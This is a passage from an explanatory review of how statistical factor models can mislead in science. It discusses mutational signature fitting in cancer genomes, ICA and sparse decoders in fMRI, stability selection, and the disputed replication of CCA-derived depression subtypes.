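The mistake in the myeloma study happened again in lung cancer. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues reported SBS3 in nearly half of the lung tumours they studied from people who had never smoked. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same study also ran HRDetect on the tumours and found the repair defect in only 16%.

Jiang and colleagues compared 13 fitting programs on 2,700 simulated sets of mutation counts from nine cancer types. The three programs that did not limit the number of signatures found 94% of the signatures present in the substitution data, but more than 38% of the signatures they reported were false. MuSiCal and the team's own program, PASA, were the most accurate on substitutions, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The rankings varied by cancer type.

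The benchmark probably makes the programs look more reliable than they are in careless use. Jiang and colleagues let each program choose only among signatures already reported in the relevant type of cancer. This standard practice prevents the error of attributing mutations in myeloma patients to tobacco, but it relies on earlier reports being right. The simulated tumours were based on the pan-cancer project's assignments, which may include too much SBS40.

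In October 2026, Sliacky and Kovacova compared five fitting programs in *Software Choice Matters in Mutational Signature Refitting*. Sigminer and musicatk gave almost identical results, while sigfit differed greatly from the rest. Four programs ranked SBS5 among the three main signatures, but sigfit put SBS25 first.

This is weak evidence of accuracy in tumours. The true signatures were unknown, and two programs that solve nearly the same least-squares problem can agree on a wrong answer. The programs also did not all use the same reference list. More seriously, most of the variants in the data were probably inherited. The tumour samples had a median of 815,684 variants each, although the researchers sequenced only the protein-coding part of the genome. Pancotti and colleagues put the median for whole tumour genomes at about 5,000 mutations. Sliacky and Kovacova identified the variants with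 HaplotypeCaller, a program for finding inherited variants, and their second dataset was a reference genome rather than a tumour. Fitting cancer signatures to inherited variants can show that programs behave differently, but not which one a cancer researcher should use.

### A colorectal signature that researchers missed

Efforts to avoid false positives can also hide a real signature. The Mutographs project extracted 16 signatures from 802 colorectal cancers with working DNA repair. One of them, SBS_D, was present in 428 of the tumours and accounted for 8.5% of all the mutations. The project reported it as a mixture of known signatures, mainly SBS5 and SBS18. In August 2026, many of the same researchers argued in *Identification and validation of a previously missed mutational signature in colorectal cancer* (Kazachkova, Otlu and colleagues, 2026) that SBS_D is a separate signature. COSMIC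 has provisionally named it SBS111.

Other large studies of colorectal cancer had analysed tumours with working and defective DNA repair together, and had not found SBS_D. Tumours with defective repair have about ten times as many mutations, and some of their signatures resemble SBS_D. To test whether mixing the tumours explained the difference, Kazachkova and colleagues added the repair-deficient tumours back to the Mutographs data, for a total of 981, and SBS_D disappeared from the results.

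The Mutographs project avoided this problem by separating the tumours, but then misidentified the signature. Researchers generally consider an extracted signature new if no mixture of known signatures reaches a cosine similarity of 0.90 with it. Before looking for a mixture, the project excluded the signatures of repair defects because the tumours did not have those defects. Kazachkova and colleagues repeated the matching with every COSMIC signature allowed.

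| Known signature | Share with exclusions | Share with all signatures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SBS1 and SBS5 (age-related) | 55% | 37% |
| SBS18 (reactive oxygen) | 33% | 0% |
| SBS34 (unknown cause) | 12% | 7% |
| SBS10c (POLD1 defect) | excluded | 44% |
| SBS15 (mismatch repair defect) | excluded | 12% |
| Cosine similarity of the mixture | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Excluding signatures in advance contributed to the wrong name, because it left SBS18 as the best available substitute and hid the resemblance to repair defects. But it does not explain why the project failed to recognise SBS_D as new. With no exclusions, the match would have been 0.98, which would have given the project even stronger reason to reject SBS_D under its usual rule. The project rejected it because 0.90 was just enough to count as a match, and because no other large study had reported such a signature. The lack of earlier reports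 was poor grounds for caution, since most of those studies had pooled their tumours in a way that concealed the signature.

There is strong evidence that SBS_D is not SBS18. The project had extracted another signature from the same tumours that matched SBS18 almost perfectly, so SBS18 was already accounted for. SBS_D mutations also tended to occur late in a tumour's development, while SBS18 mutations usually occurred early or throughout. SBS_D mutations were less common where DNA is wrapped around proteins to form nucleosomes, whereas SBS18 mutations were more common there.

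Kazachkova and colleagues also found SBS_D in three other groups totalling 2,616 patients, from the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They used the same extraction program each time, so an error in the method could have recurred. Two other programs, including MuSiCal, extracted the signature from the original tumours, which makes such an error less likely.

A mixture of repair-defect signatures is harder to rule out, given the similarity of 0.98. Kazachkova and colleagues found no disease-causing POLD1 mutations in the 802 tumours. Tumours known to have a POLD1 or mismatch repair defect also had 10 to 100 times as many mutations. But tumours with SBS_D had about 1.3 times as many small insertions and deletions as those without it, which could reflect a milder repair problem. Kazachkova and colleagues suggest that POLD1, which helps copy DNA and correct copying errors, becomes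 less accurate late in the tumour's growth. They say that only laboratory experiments can establish the cause, and that SBS_D might still consist of several smaller signatures.

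## What shapes an fMRI component besides brain activity?

An fMRI scan measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through the extra oxygen-rich blood that flows to active parts of the brain. The same signal changes when a person breathes or moves their head, so a component can come from these instead of brain activity. A component's shape also depends on the algorithm that found it and on how many components the researcher asked for.

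### From a scan to maps and time courses

A scan is a table with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, write the usual model as:

X(t, v) = M₁(t)C₁(v) + M₂(t)C₂(v) + …

ICA models X(t, v), the signal in voxel v at time t, as a sum of components. Each component has a map, C, which gives its strength in every voxel, and a time course, M, which gives its level at every moment. Suppose a voxel has a value of 2 in a visual map and 1 in a head-motion map. When the visual time course is at 3 and the motion time course is at −1, the model predicts a signal of 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Unlike NMF, ICA allows negative values.

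Before running independent component analysis (ICA), researchers usually use principal component analysis to reduce the data to as many dimensions as they want components. They then use spatial ICA to look for maps that are independent of each other, or temporal ICA to look for independent time courses. Most fMRI researchers use the spatial version, because a scan has far more voxels than time points and detecting dependence takes many samples. According to *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation*, both versions can work well when their assumptions hold.

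### Do the algorithms look for independence or sparsity?

Two maps are independent if a voxel's value in one gives no information about its value in the other. If 15% of voxels are active in one map and 20% in another, the maps can be independent only if exactly 3% are active in both. Daubechies and colleagues pointed out that there is no physical reason for brain patterns to overlap by this amount. They argued that the two most common algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, succeed because they are good at finding sparse maps, in which few voxels are active.

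They tested this on simulated maps of 100 × 100 voxels, each with one active box. In one test, the boxes covered 15% and 20% of their maps and overlapped in 300 voxels, which made the maps independent, but neither algorithm could separate them. When the researchers moved one box to remove the overlap, both algorithms separated the maps, even though the maps were no longer independent. With smaller boxes, covering 4% and 5% of their maps, both algorithms succeeded regardless of the overlap.

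Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) explained the failures differently in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*. In their usual settings, Infomax and FastICA assume that the distribution of values in a map has a single peak and heavy tails, meaning that a few values lie very far from the average. The distributions for the medium and large boxes had two peaks. Their excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, was close to zero, as in a Gaussian distribution. ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources, so the algorithms had little information for separating these ones.

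Calhoun and colleagues rebuilt the simulation using only independent maps and added a box that filled nearly the whole picture. The table shows the average error for each algorithm. An error of 0 is perfect, and they counted anything below 0.1 as good. ICA-EBM is a newer algorithm that assumes less about the shape of the distribution.

| Box size | Excess kurtosis of the two maps | Infomax | FastICA | ICA-EBM |
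|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Infomax and FastICA did best on the very large boxes, where almost every voxel was active. This rules out the simplest version of the sparsity argument. But ICA subtracts the average from each map and ignores its sign, so it treats a map with a few inactive voxels much like one with a few active voxels. The very large boxes are therefore also sparse when measured from the average, and Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that sparsity depends on where one puts zero.

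Calhoun and colleagues also found a mistake in another argument by Daubechies and colleagues, who had shown ICA separating two supposedly Gaussian components and took this as a sign that sparsity was responsible. Each component switched at random between a wide bell curve and a narrow one, which made it strongly non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis above 3. Ordinary ICA theory therefore predicts that the algorithms will separate them.

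Daubechies and colleagues also tested the algorithms on real scans, which Calhoun and colleagues did not reanalyse. Three people watched two flashing checkerboard wedges, whose overlap the researchers varied. The algorithms did little or no better when the wedges overlapped by the amount that independence requires. They usually did better when the researchers analysed the whole brain instead of only the visual areas that responded, which made active voxels a smaller share of the total. These results are reasonable evidence that exact independence matters little in practice. They don't show whether sparsity or heavy tails helped the algorithms, because adding thousands of inactive voxels increases both.

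On either account, the standard algorithms work best on components in which a small minority of voxels stand out, and they can fail on broad, overlapping patterns. Daubechies and colleagues saw this failure when they reanalysed scans of people looking at faces, houses, cats and five other kinds of picture. Each kind produces its own pattern in the same part of the brain, but ICA returned a single component for the whole task. The researchers recovered separate patterns only after rearranging the data so that each series contained one kind of picture. They could then identify which kind of picture a person was looking at with 89% accuracy using Infomax and 82% using FastICA, compared with 96% in the original study, which did not use ICA.

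### Changing the seed, the algorithm or the number of components

A program called ICASSO measures how much the random starting point affects the results of algorithms such as Infomax and FastICA. It runs the algorithm many times, groups similar maps into clusters, and gives each cluster a quality index. The index is the average similarity of maps inside the cluster to each other minus their average similarity to maps outside it. If the maps in a cluster have an average correlation of 0.97 with each other and 0.05 with maps outside it, the index is 0.92.

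Wei, Bao and Fan (2022), in *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis*, used ICASSO on scans of two people. One received mild electrical stimulation of the lower back, and the other moved his right foot or imagined moving it. In the stimulation scan, the highest median ICASSO index was 0.98 for Infomax and 0.95 for FastICA, but the difference was not statistically significant. Despite these high medians, one FastICA component had a correlation of only 0.005 with its counterpart when Wei and colleagues repeated the whole ICASSO procedure with different numbers of runs. The lowest correlation for Infomax was 0.97. In the foot-movement scan, every component from both algorithms had a correlation above 0.99 with its counterpart, so a method that is stable on one scan may not be stable on another.

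Some algorithms, such as JADE and RADICAL, avoid the problem by not using random starts, so they always give the same answer for the same data. In the stimulation scan, however, JADE's worst-matching component had a correlation of 0.10 with the nearest Infomax component, and RADICAL's had 0.03. At least one algorithm in each comparison must have been wrong about something, even if it was repeatable. Wei and colleagues used Infomax as the reference because it was the most stable, but that does not show that its maps were accurate.

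The number of components matters too. Pendse, Borsook and Becerra (2011), in *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection*, explain that asking for too few leaves sources mixed together, while asking for too many can split one source into two with similar time courses. An earlier study had found the default mode network in three pieces, but Pendse and colleagues caution that such pieces can be real subdivisions of a network rather than errors.

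ICASSO leaves the researcher to decide what index is high enough. Pendse and colleagues developed RAICAR-N to replace this judgement with a statistical test:

1. Run ICA several times, on one person's scan or on different people.
2. Match each map with the most similar map from every other run.
3. Average the correlations within each matched set. This is the component's reproducibility.
4. Shuffle all the maps randomly among the runs and match them again. Repeat this many times to see what reproducibility arises by chance.
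5. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of shuffled results at least as reproducible as the real one.

They applied it to resting scans of 23 people and looked for eight networks that earlier researchers had described. When they ran ICA on each person separately, four of the eight were significantly reproducible, two narrowly missed the cutoff of 0.05, and two did not appear among the reproducible components. When they ran ICA on 50 random groups of five people, all eight networks were significantly reproducible, along with six other components.

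The second result looks stronger partly because ICA had more data in each run. The groups were also not independent, because about three-quarters of all possible pairs of five-person groups drawn from 23 people share at least one person. The test shows that the networks do not depend on a particular seed or a few unusual people, but a replication in new volunteers would show more.

### Stable components caused by movement or the scanner

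Pendse and colleagues warn that a component caused by an artefact can be highly reproducible. For example, everyone's head moves a little, and a scanner fault can affect everyone scanned on that machine. ICASSO and RAICAR-N cannot distinguish these components from brain networks because they measure only whether a map recurs.

Researchers recognise components that don't come from brain activity by their location, shape and timing. Head motion often produces a ring around the edge of the brain, because voxels there contain brain tissue at one moment and fluid or skull at the next. The time course of a motion component tends to have sudden jumps. Brain networks lie mostly in grey matter and change slowly, since blood flow takes several seconds to respond. A component concentrated in the fluid-filled ventricles or in large blood vessels is more likely to come from pulse or breathing, and stripes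 that follow the slices of the scan suggest a problem with the scanner. Some programs combine such clues to label components automatically.

The more direct check, as with the contaminated tumour samples, is to measure the suspected cause separately. Image-alignment software estimates how far the head shifted and rotated between images, and sensors can record heartbeat and breathing. A close match between a component's time course and one of these measurements is good evidence of an artefact if the cause is unrelated to what the person was doing.

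Head motion is often related to the task. A volunteer who tenses one foot on command may also move his head slightly at the same time, so a motion component and a real movement network would have similar time courses. Removing everything that correlates with motion could then remove the network too. In a design like Wei and colleagues' second scan, the periods of imagined movement would help, because a component that also appears when the foot is still is less likely to come from head motion. Studies that link brain scans to psychiatric symptoms have the same problem, since patients may move more than healthy volunteers.

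### Sparse decoders

Unlike ICA, a decoder is trained with labels for what each person was seeing or doing, and it learns to predict these labels from the voxels. A linear decoder multiplies each voxel's signal by a weight and adds up the results. A sparse decoder sets most of the weights to zero, and researchers often treat the remaining voxels as a map of the regions involved.

The Lasso is a common way to build a sparse model, but its choice between identical features is arbitrary, as explained earlier. Real voxels are rarely identical, but neighbours are often so similar that a small difference decides which one gets the weight. Suppose voxels A and B have a correlation of 0.95, their correlations with the task are 0.60 and 0.58, and all three variables have a standard deviation of 1. The Lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. With λ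 = 0.3, it gives A a weight of 0.60 − 0.3 = 0.3. B's remaining association with the task, after allowing for A, is 0.58 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.295. This is just below λ, so the Lasso gives B zero weight, because any other weight would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error term.

A map of this decoder would show A but not B. In another group of volunteers, chance could easily put B slightly ahead, and the map would then show B instead. The *elastic net* reduces the problem by adding a penalty on squared weights, which is smaller when similar voxels share weight. Adding half the sum of the squared weights to the calculation above gives A a weight of 0.11 and B a weight of 0.09.

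Baldassarre, Pontil and Mourão-Miranda (2017), in *Sparsity Is Better with Stability*, compared several such penalties on 122,128-voxel scans of 16 men looking at pleasant or unpleasant pictures. They trained each decoder on 15 of the men and tested it on the other, leaving out each man in turn. They measured stability as the overlap between the voxels selected by any two of the 16 decoders, minus the overlap expected by chance.

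They also compared three ways of setting penalty strength. The first aimed for accuracy alone, the second balanced accuracy with overlap, and the third balanced accuracy with the correlation between the decoders' weights. The table shows results for the first two.

| Penalty | Chosen for | Accuracy | Voxels used | Overlap beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | Accuracy | 86% | 0.64% | 52% |
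| Lasso | Accuracy and overlap | 82% | 0.25% | 59% |
| Elastic net | Accuracy | 88% | 84% | 2% |
| Elastic net | Accuracy and overlap | 84% | 3% | 81% |
| Sparse total variation | Accuracy | 86% | 12% | 20% |
| Sparse total variation | Accuracy and overlap | 81% | 3% | 67% |

Sparse total variation also encourages neighbouring voxels to have equal weights. When Baldassarre and colleagues chose settings for accuracy alone, the three decoders were almost equally accurate but used from 0.64% to 84% of the voxels, so accuracy gave little help in deciding which map to believe. Choosing for overlap as well lowered accuracy by about four or five percentage points and made the maps much more alike. The main clusters were then in nearly the same places, including visual areas and the anterior cingulate, a region associated with emotion.

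Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2012), in *Model sparsity and brain pattern interpretation of classification models in neuroimaging*, had already found a trade-off between accurate decoding and reproducible maps. They used three other kinds of decoder and compared separate halves of the data. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* reports a similar trade-off with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic field. Changing how the Lasso's penalty was chosen lowered average performance from 0.83 to 0.79 but doubled the maps' score on the paper's own measure of interpretability, from 0.31 to 0.62.

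The overlap figures from the picture experiment are probably too high. Any two of the 16 decoders shared 14 of their 15 training subjects, so maps from two separate groups of men would probably agree less. Baldassarre and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant, but with only 16 people they could easily have missed a real difference.

### Why a large weight may not mark a signal

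A decoder's map can mislead even if it is stable. Haufe and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a decoder can give large weights to places whose activity is statistically independent of the process under study.

Suppose voxel C contains a response to the task plus noise from breathing, and voxel D contains only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts D from C to cancel the noise, so it gives C a weight of 1 and D a weight of −1. On a map of the weights, D looks as important as C, although D by itself contains no information about the task.

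Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights into an *activation pattern*, which shows how strongly each voxel varies with the decoder's output. In this example the output is the pure response, and C varies with it but D does not, so D no longer appears in the map. The same conversion helps with voxels that the Lasso leaves out. In the earlier example, the decoder's output was 0.3 times voxel A, so its covariance with A is 0.3 and its covariance with B is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The activation pattern therefore shows both voxels at almost equal strength, even though B's weight was zero.

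An activation pattern shows only which voxels vary with the prediction. If people move their heads more when they see unpleasant pictures, a decoder can predict well from the motion, and the pattern will correctly show where motion affected the scan.

### Stability selection

A more formal way to deal with unstable choices comes from Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*. The researcher draws a random half of the samples, runs a method such as the Lasso, and notes which variables it selects. After about 100 repetitions, the researcher keeps the variables that were selected in at least a fraction π of the runs, such as 90%. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false selections, E[V], has an upper limit:

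E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here p is the number of variables and q is the average number selected in each run. With 10,000 voxels, 100 selected per run and π at 0.9, the limit is 100² / (0.8 × 10,000) = 1.25.

If each run selects 100 of 10,000 voxels, an irrelevant voxel has at most a 1% chance of being selected. Two halves that share no samples are independent, so its chance of being selected in both is at most 1 in 10,000. A voxel selected in 90% of all halves must be selected in both members of at least 80% of such pairs. For an irrelevant voxel, the chance of this is at most 0.0001 / 0.8, or 0.000125. Multiplying by 10,000 voxels gives the formula's limit of 1.25 expected false voxels. The formula limits the number of false voxels, not their share of those that pass, so one or two false voxels matter much more when three pass than when 100 do.

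The formula assumes that the selection method does at least as well as random guessing, which is rarely a concern, and that it treats all the irrelevant variables alike, so that each is equally likely to be selected. Statisticians call the second assumption *exchangeability*, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that nothing guarantees it in real data. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice, but reports that the limit was quite reliable in experiments with the Lasso.

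Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of bacteria, trying to predict vitamin production from the activity of 4,088 genes. They left six relevant genes unchanged and shuffled the values of the rest among the samples, so they knew which selections would be false. The ordinary Lasso, with its penalty set by the usual method, selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled, and a version that also varied the penalty at random ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one.

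The exchangeability assumption fails in brain scans because an irrelevant voxel next to an active one will share some of its signal, so the Lasso will select it more often than an irrelevant voxel elsewhere. In the gene data, shuffling had removed any such link between relevant and irrelevant genes. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids the assumption by limiting the expected number of selected variables that the original method would rarely choose. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) argues that this is nearly the same in practice as limiting false selections, because a variable so closely tied to the signal is hard to regard as noise. That is reasonable for a voxel beside an active region, but less so for one that follows the task because of head motion.

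The method can also discard real signals. If the Lasso picks voxel A in half the runs and the nearly identical voxel B in the other half, neither reaches the 90% threshold, and the region disappears from the map. The theorem assumes independent samples. Baldassarre and colleagues had 1,344 scans but only 16 people, so a researcher using their data would need to draw half of the people in each run rather than half of the scans.

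Even where the limit holds, a correctly selected voxel may not respond to the task. The theorem counts a variable as relevant if the best predictor gives it a nonzero weight. Voxel D contained only breathing noise, but it counts as relevant because the decoder needs it to remove the breathing noise from voxel C. A researcher would therefore be wrong to call D a task region, even if stability selection correctly kept it.

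## Did the depression subtypes found in brain scans replicate?

Doctors diagnose depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients with the same diagnosis can share few symptoms. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (2016), Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues reported four subtypes based on brain scans. The subtypes also seemed to predict who would benefit from transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which stimulates the brain through the scalp. When another team repeated the main steps on different patients, it found correlations between brain connectivity and symptoms as high as the original study's, but chance alone would produce correlations that high.

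### Pairing brain connections with symptoms

A connection in this research is usually a correlation: two brain regions are strongly connected if their fMRI signals rise and fall together. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) starts with two tables describing the same people, here their connections, X, and their symptoms, Y. It looks for the weights a and b that make this correlation as high as possible:

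r = corr(Xa, Yb)

Suppose the weights in a are 0.6 for one connection and −0.4 for another. A patient whose values for these connections are 2 and 1 gets a brain score of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. The weights in b turn the patient's symptoms into a single score in the same way. The two sets of weights form a pair of factors, and r is their canonical correlation. CCA then finds further pairs whose scores are uncorrelated with those of earlier pairs.

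Sparse CCA adds the Lasso's penalty, which sets many of the weights to zero. Drysdale and colleagues instead selected connections that correlated with symptoms and then ran ordinary CCA on those connections, using the same patients for both steps.

### How the original study found four subtypes

Drysdale and colleagues looked for subtypes in 220 patients from two sites. All were depressed at the time, and at least two antidepressants had failed to help them. The researchers measured connections between 258 brain regions, which gave more than 33,000 connections per patient, and used a standard scale to rate 17 symptoms. They then took four steps:

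1. Select connections that correlated with at least one symptom at p < 0.005.
2. Run CCA on the selected connections and the 17 symptoms.
3. Calculate each patient's brain scores for the first two pairs of factors.
4. Group patients with similar scores by hierarchical clustering.

The first pair linked connections in frontal and reward-related regions to slowed movement and anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure. The second linked connections in emotion-related regions to anxiety and insomnia. The study reports squared correlations of 0.91 and 0.95, so the correlations were about 0.95 and 0.97.

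The first step is a weak filter. If the symptoms were unrelated to the brain and to each other, each connection would still have an 8% chance of passing for at least one of the 17 symptoms, so about 2,700 connections would pass by chance.

The treatment result was the most striking. The table shows how many patients in each subtype improved after five weeks of TMS. Patients counted as improved if their symptom score fell by more than 25%.

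| Subtype | Prominent symptoms | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anxiety, fatigue | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| 2 | Fatigue | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| 3 | Anhedonia, slowed movement | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| 4 | Anxiety, anhedonia, slowed movement | 8 of 27 (30%) |

Drysdale and colleagues reported two other results in support of the subtypes, but neither shows that the subtypes are separate groups. When they scanned 50 patients again four to six weeks later, 90% fell into the same subtype. Most patients would also get the same label twice if fixed boundaries were drawn through a continuous range. Their classifiers also distinguished patients from healthy people with 86% accuracy in a new sample of 477, but a classifier can recognise depression without there being four kinds of it.

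### How noise produces a high correlation

CCA can find a high correlation in data that contain no relationship at all. Suppose a researcher has 100 people, 20 brain variables and 20 symptom variables, all of them random noise. The best combination of the brain variables will explain about 20% of the variation in any one symptom by chance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. CCA can also choose the combination of symptoms that is easiest to match, which pushes the correlation higher. In large samples of noise, the highest squared correlation approaches this limit:

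r² = (√(c₁(1 − c₂)) + √(c₂(1 − c₁)))²

Here c₁ is the number of brain variables divided by the number of people, and c₂ is the same ratio for symptoms. Both are 0.2 in this example, so r² = (0.4 + 0.4)² = 0.64, and r = 0.8. With the same 40 variables, the correlation falls as the number of people grows.

| People | Highest correlation expected from noise |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 |
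| 10,000 | 0.09 |

With only 40 people, as many as there are variables, the limit is a perfect correlation of 1.

The study by Drysdale and colleagues was close to that extreme. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2019) reports that the study used 178 connections and 17 symptoms for 220 patients. With those numbers, the formula gives a correlation of 0.99 for pure noise, even without selecting connections for their correlation with symptoms. The original correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 are therefore no evidence of a relationship, although one could still exist.

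Having too few people per variable makes CCA's weights unreliable, as well as its correlation. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues used simulations and large brain-imaging datasets in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (2024) to show that the resulting factors can be badly wrong. They concluded that the sample sizes common in brain imaging are too small for stable results. Dinga and colleagues cite textbooks that recommend between 10 and 42 people per variable, but the original procedure had about 1.3.

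A large sample does not guarantee stable factors either. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* applied CCA to more than 9,000 children aged 9 to 11, using the thickness of the brain's cortex instead of its connections. The first pair of factors had a correlation of 0.21 when cortical thickness was compared with cognitive test scores, and 0.13 when it was compared with ratings of behavioural problems. Both correlations were statistically significant, but only the cognitive result was consistently stable. We can't infer from these figures how strong the link should be in Drysdale's patients, who were depressed adults.

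### Repeating the analysis on Dutch patients

Dinga and colleagues applied the procedure to 187 people in the Netherlands with depression, an anxiety disorder or both. They selected 150 connections, which kept the ratio of connections to patients about the same as in the original study, and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.97. The usual significance test gave p < 0.0001. But that test is valid only if the connections are chosen without looking at the symptoms, and the researchers had used the symptoms to choose them.

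To correct for this, Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptoms among the patients, so that each scan was paired with someone else's symptoms, then selected connections and ran CCA again. They repeated this 1,999 times. The first correlation was at least as high in about 64% of the shuffled datasets, and the second in about 99%. Once the test included the selection step, the correlations that had seemed overwhelming were no higher than would be expected by chance.

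They also tested the factors ten times, each time on a different tenth of the patients, whose data they had left out of both the selection and the fit. The average correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07. Leaving out just one patient changed the factors' weights dramatically.

The evidence for distinct subtypes was also weak. Three clusters fit the Dutch data best on the index that Drysdale and colleagues had used to choose their number of clusters. Dinga and colleagues compared this result with simulated patients drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution, a check that cancer researchers have also used for tumour subtypes. The simulated data scored at least as well 45% of the time on that index and 19% of the time on a second one. The original study had not made this comparison, so its four clusters might also have been divisions of one continuous distribution.

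The Dutch study was not an exact replication. All of Drysdale's patients were actively depressed and had not responded to medication, whereas 30% of the Dutch participants were below the usual cutoff for depression when scanned. The Dutch study also used a different symptom questionnaire and more scanning sites. A real relationship in severely depressed patients might not show up in such a sample. But these differences do not make the original statistics reliable, because the Dutch data show that the procedure can produce near-perfect correlations that disappear in new patients.

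Dinga and colleagues did not retest the treatment claim, and they acknowledged some evidence for the original study. Drysdale's team had assigned another group of patients to subtypes using only their scans, and each subtype's symptoms resembled those in the first group. This result would be unlikely if the connections and symptoms were entirely unrelated, but it does not establish that there are four subtypes, because patients at different points on a continuum would also have different symptoms.

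If patients lie on a continuum, dividing them into subtypes could also make treatment decisions worse. A small change in a patient's scan could move them from subtype 1 to subtype 2 and cut their predicted chance of improvement from about 80% to 20%. Dinga and colleagues recommended using the brain scores directly instead of subtypes.

### The original group's answer

In *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression* (Grosenick, Shi and colleagues, 2018), Drysdale's group responded to an early version of the criticism. They went back to the original 220 patients, repeatedly fitted CCA to 90% of them and tested it on the other 10%. The median correlation in the held-out patients was 0.56 with 20 connections, but it fell as they added more, to just above 0.1 with 190. The original study had used 178, so the group's own results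 support the criticism that its procedure overfitted. They also suggest that a simpler model would have found a real correlation.

Grosenick and colleagues then added a penalty on squared weights, as in ridge regression. With this version, called regularised CCA, the best held-out correlation rose to 0.74, using 160 connections. However, they had tried more than a thousand combinations of settings and picked the best using the same held-out patients, so they noted that a fair estimate of prediction would need a further test set.

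They also argued that the Dutch sample was too mixed. In a similarly mixed group of 184 of their own patients, whose data were prepared in the same way as the Dutch data, 10 of 16 symptoms correlated with more connections than expected by chance, compared with 14 of 16 in the original patients, and the correlations were weaker. This makes it plausible that Dinga and colleagues missed a real effect. Their objection that the Dutch analysis had not corrected for scanner differences does not apply to the published paper, which describes a correction for study site.

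*Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity* (Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues, 2024) followed with a larger analysis of 328 patients scanned on one machine. This time the researchers chose the settings using one part of the data and tested them on another. The first correlation was 0.91 in the patients used for fitting and 0.49 in the held-out patients.

| Study | Patients | Method | First correlation in held-out patients |
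|---|---|---|---|
| Dinga and colleagues | 187 | CCA, 150 connections | 0.07 |
| Grosenick and colleagues | 220 | CCA, 20 connections | 0.56 |
| Grosenick and colleagues | 220 | CCA, 190 connections | about 0.1 |
| Grosenick and colleagues | 220 | Regularised CCA, 160 connections | 0.74 |
| Dunlop and colleagues | 328 | Regularised CCA | 0.49 |

The 0.49 figure is the most trustworthy evidence for a link between brain connections and symptoms in these patients. Three pairs of factors predicted symptoms in held-out patients better than chance: one for mood and anxiety, one for anhedonia, and one for insomnia. In the original study, anxiety and insomnia belonged to the same factor. Some of the original patients were also in the new sample, and Dunlop and colleagues say their study is not a replication.

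The evidence for separate subtypes remains weaker. Dunlop and colleagues again found four clusters, and the clustering was stronger than in data with shuffled symptoms (p = 0.004). But a continuous, unevenly spread population might also produce that result, and they write that patients did not fall into markedly discrete groups. They found the clusters using only the first two factors. The clustering was not significant when they included the insomnia factor, or when they grouped patients by their brain connections without using symptoms.

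The treatment result also changed. Among 204 patients who completed TMS, those in the two subtypes with less anhedonia were more likely to improve (p = 0.031). Dunlop and colleagues describe this as consistent with the original 2016 study, but it matches only loosely. In that study, subtypes 1 and 2 had less anhedonia, and together 66% of their patients improved, compared with 49% in subtypes 3 and 4. But subtype 2 had the lowest response rate, and subtype 3 had the second highest. Less anhedonia may well predict a better response to TMS, but that is a much simpler claim than the one about four subtypes.

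### Other studies of brain connections and symptoms

Sparse CCA results replicated better in a study of young people. In *Linked dimensions of psychopathology and connectivity in functional brain networks*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2018) found patterns of brain connections linked to mood, psychosis, fear and disruptive behaviour. The patterns largely reappeared in participants they had kept out of the original analysis. But those participants belonged to the same larger research project, so an artefact of its scanner or procedures could have reappeared too.

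Recent research on depression has often proposed new subtypes instead of testing the original four. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (2024) reports six in 801 people, using scores for brain circuits that the researchers chose in advance on theoretical grounds. *Heterogeneity of brain functional connectivity, transcriptome, and neurotransmitter profiles* (2025) looks for new subtypes in the brain connections of 829 patients. Neither can confirm the 2016 subtypes without checking whether its subtypes group the same patients together. The FLoRA Replication Atlas lists one failed replication of *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, probably the Dutch study, and no others.

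Dunlop and colleagues reported in 2024 that a clinical trial was under way to test TMS treatment chosen according to each patient's subtype. The trial could show whether the subtypes are useful to doctors, even if the boundaries between them are arbitrary.

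## Can a factor model find structure in neural recordings that the neurons lack?

Recordings of individual neurons and muscles are more direct than fMRI scans, but factor models can still find patterns in them that the nervous system did not produce. Some of these patterns come from the microscope or the mechanics of a limb, and others from the factor model's arithmetic.

### Crediting one neuron's activity to another

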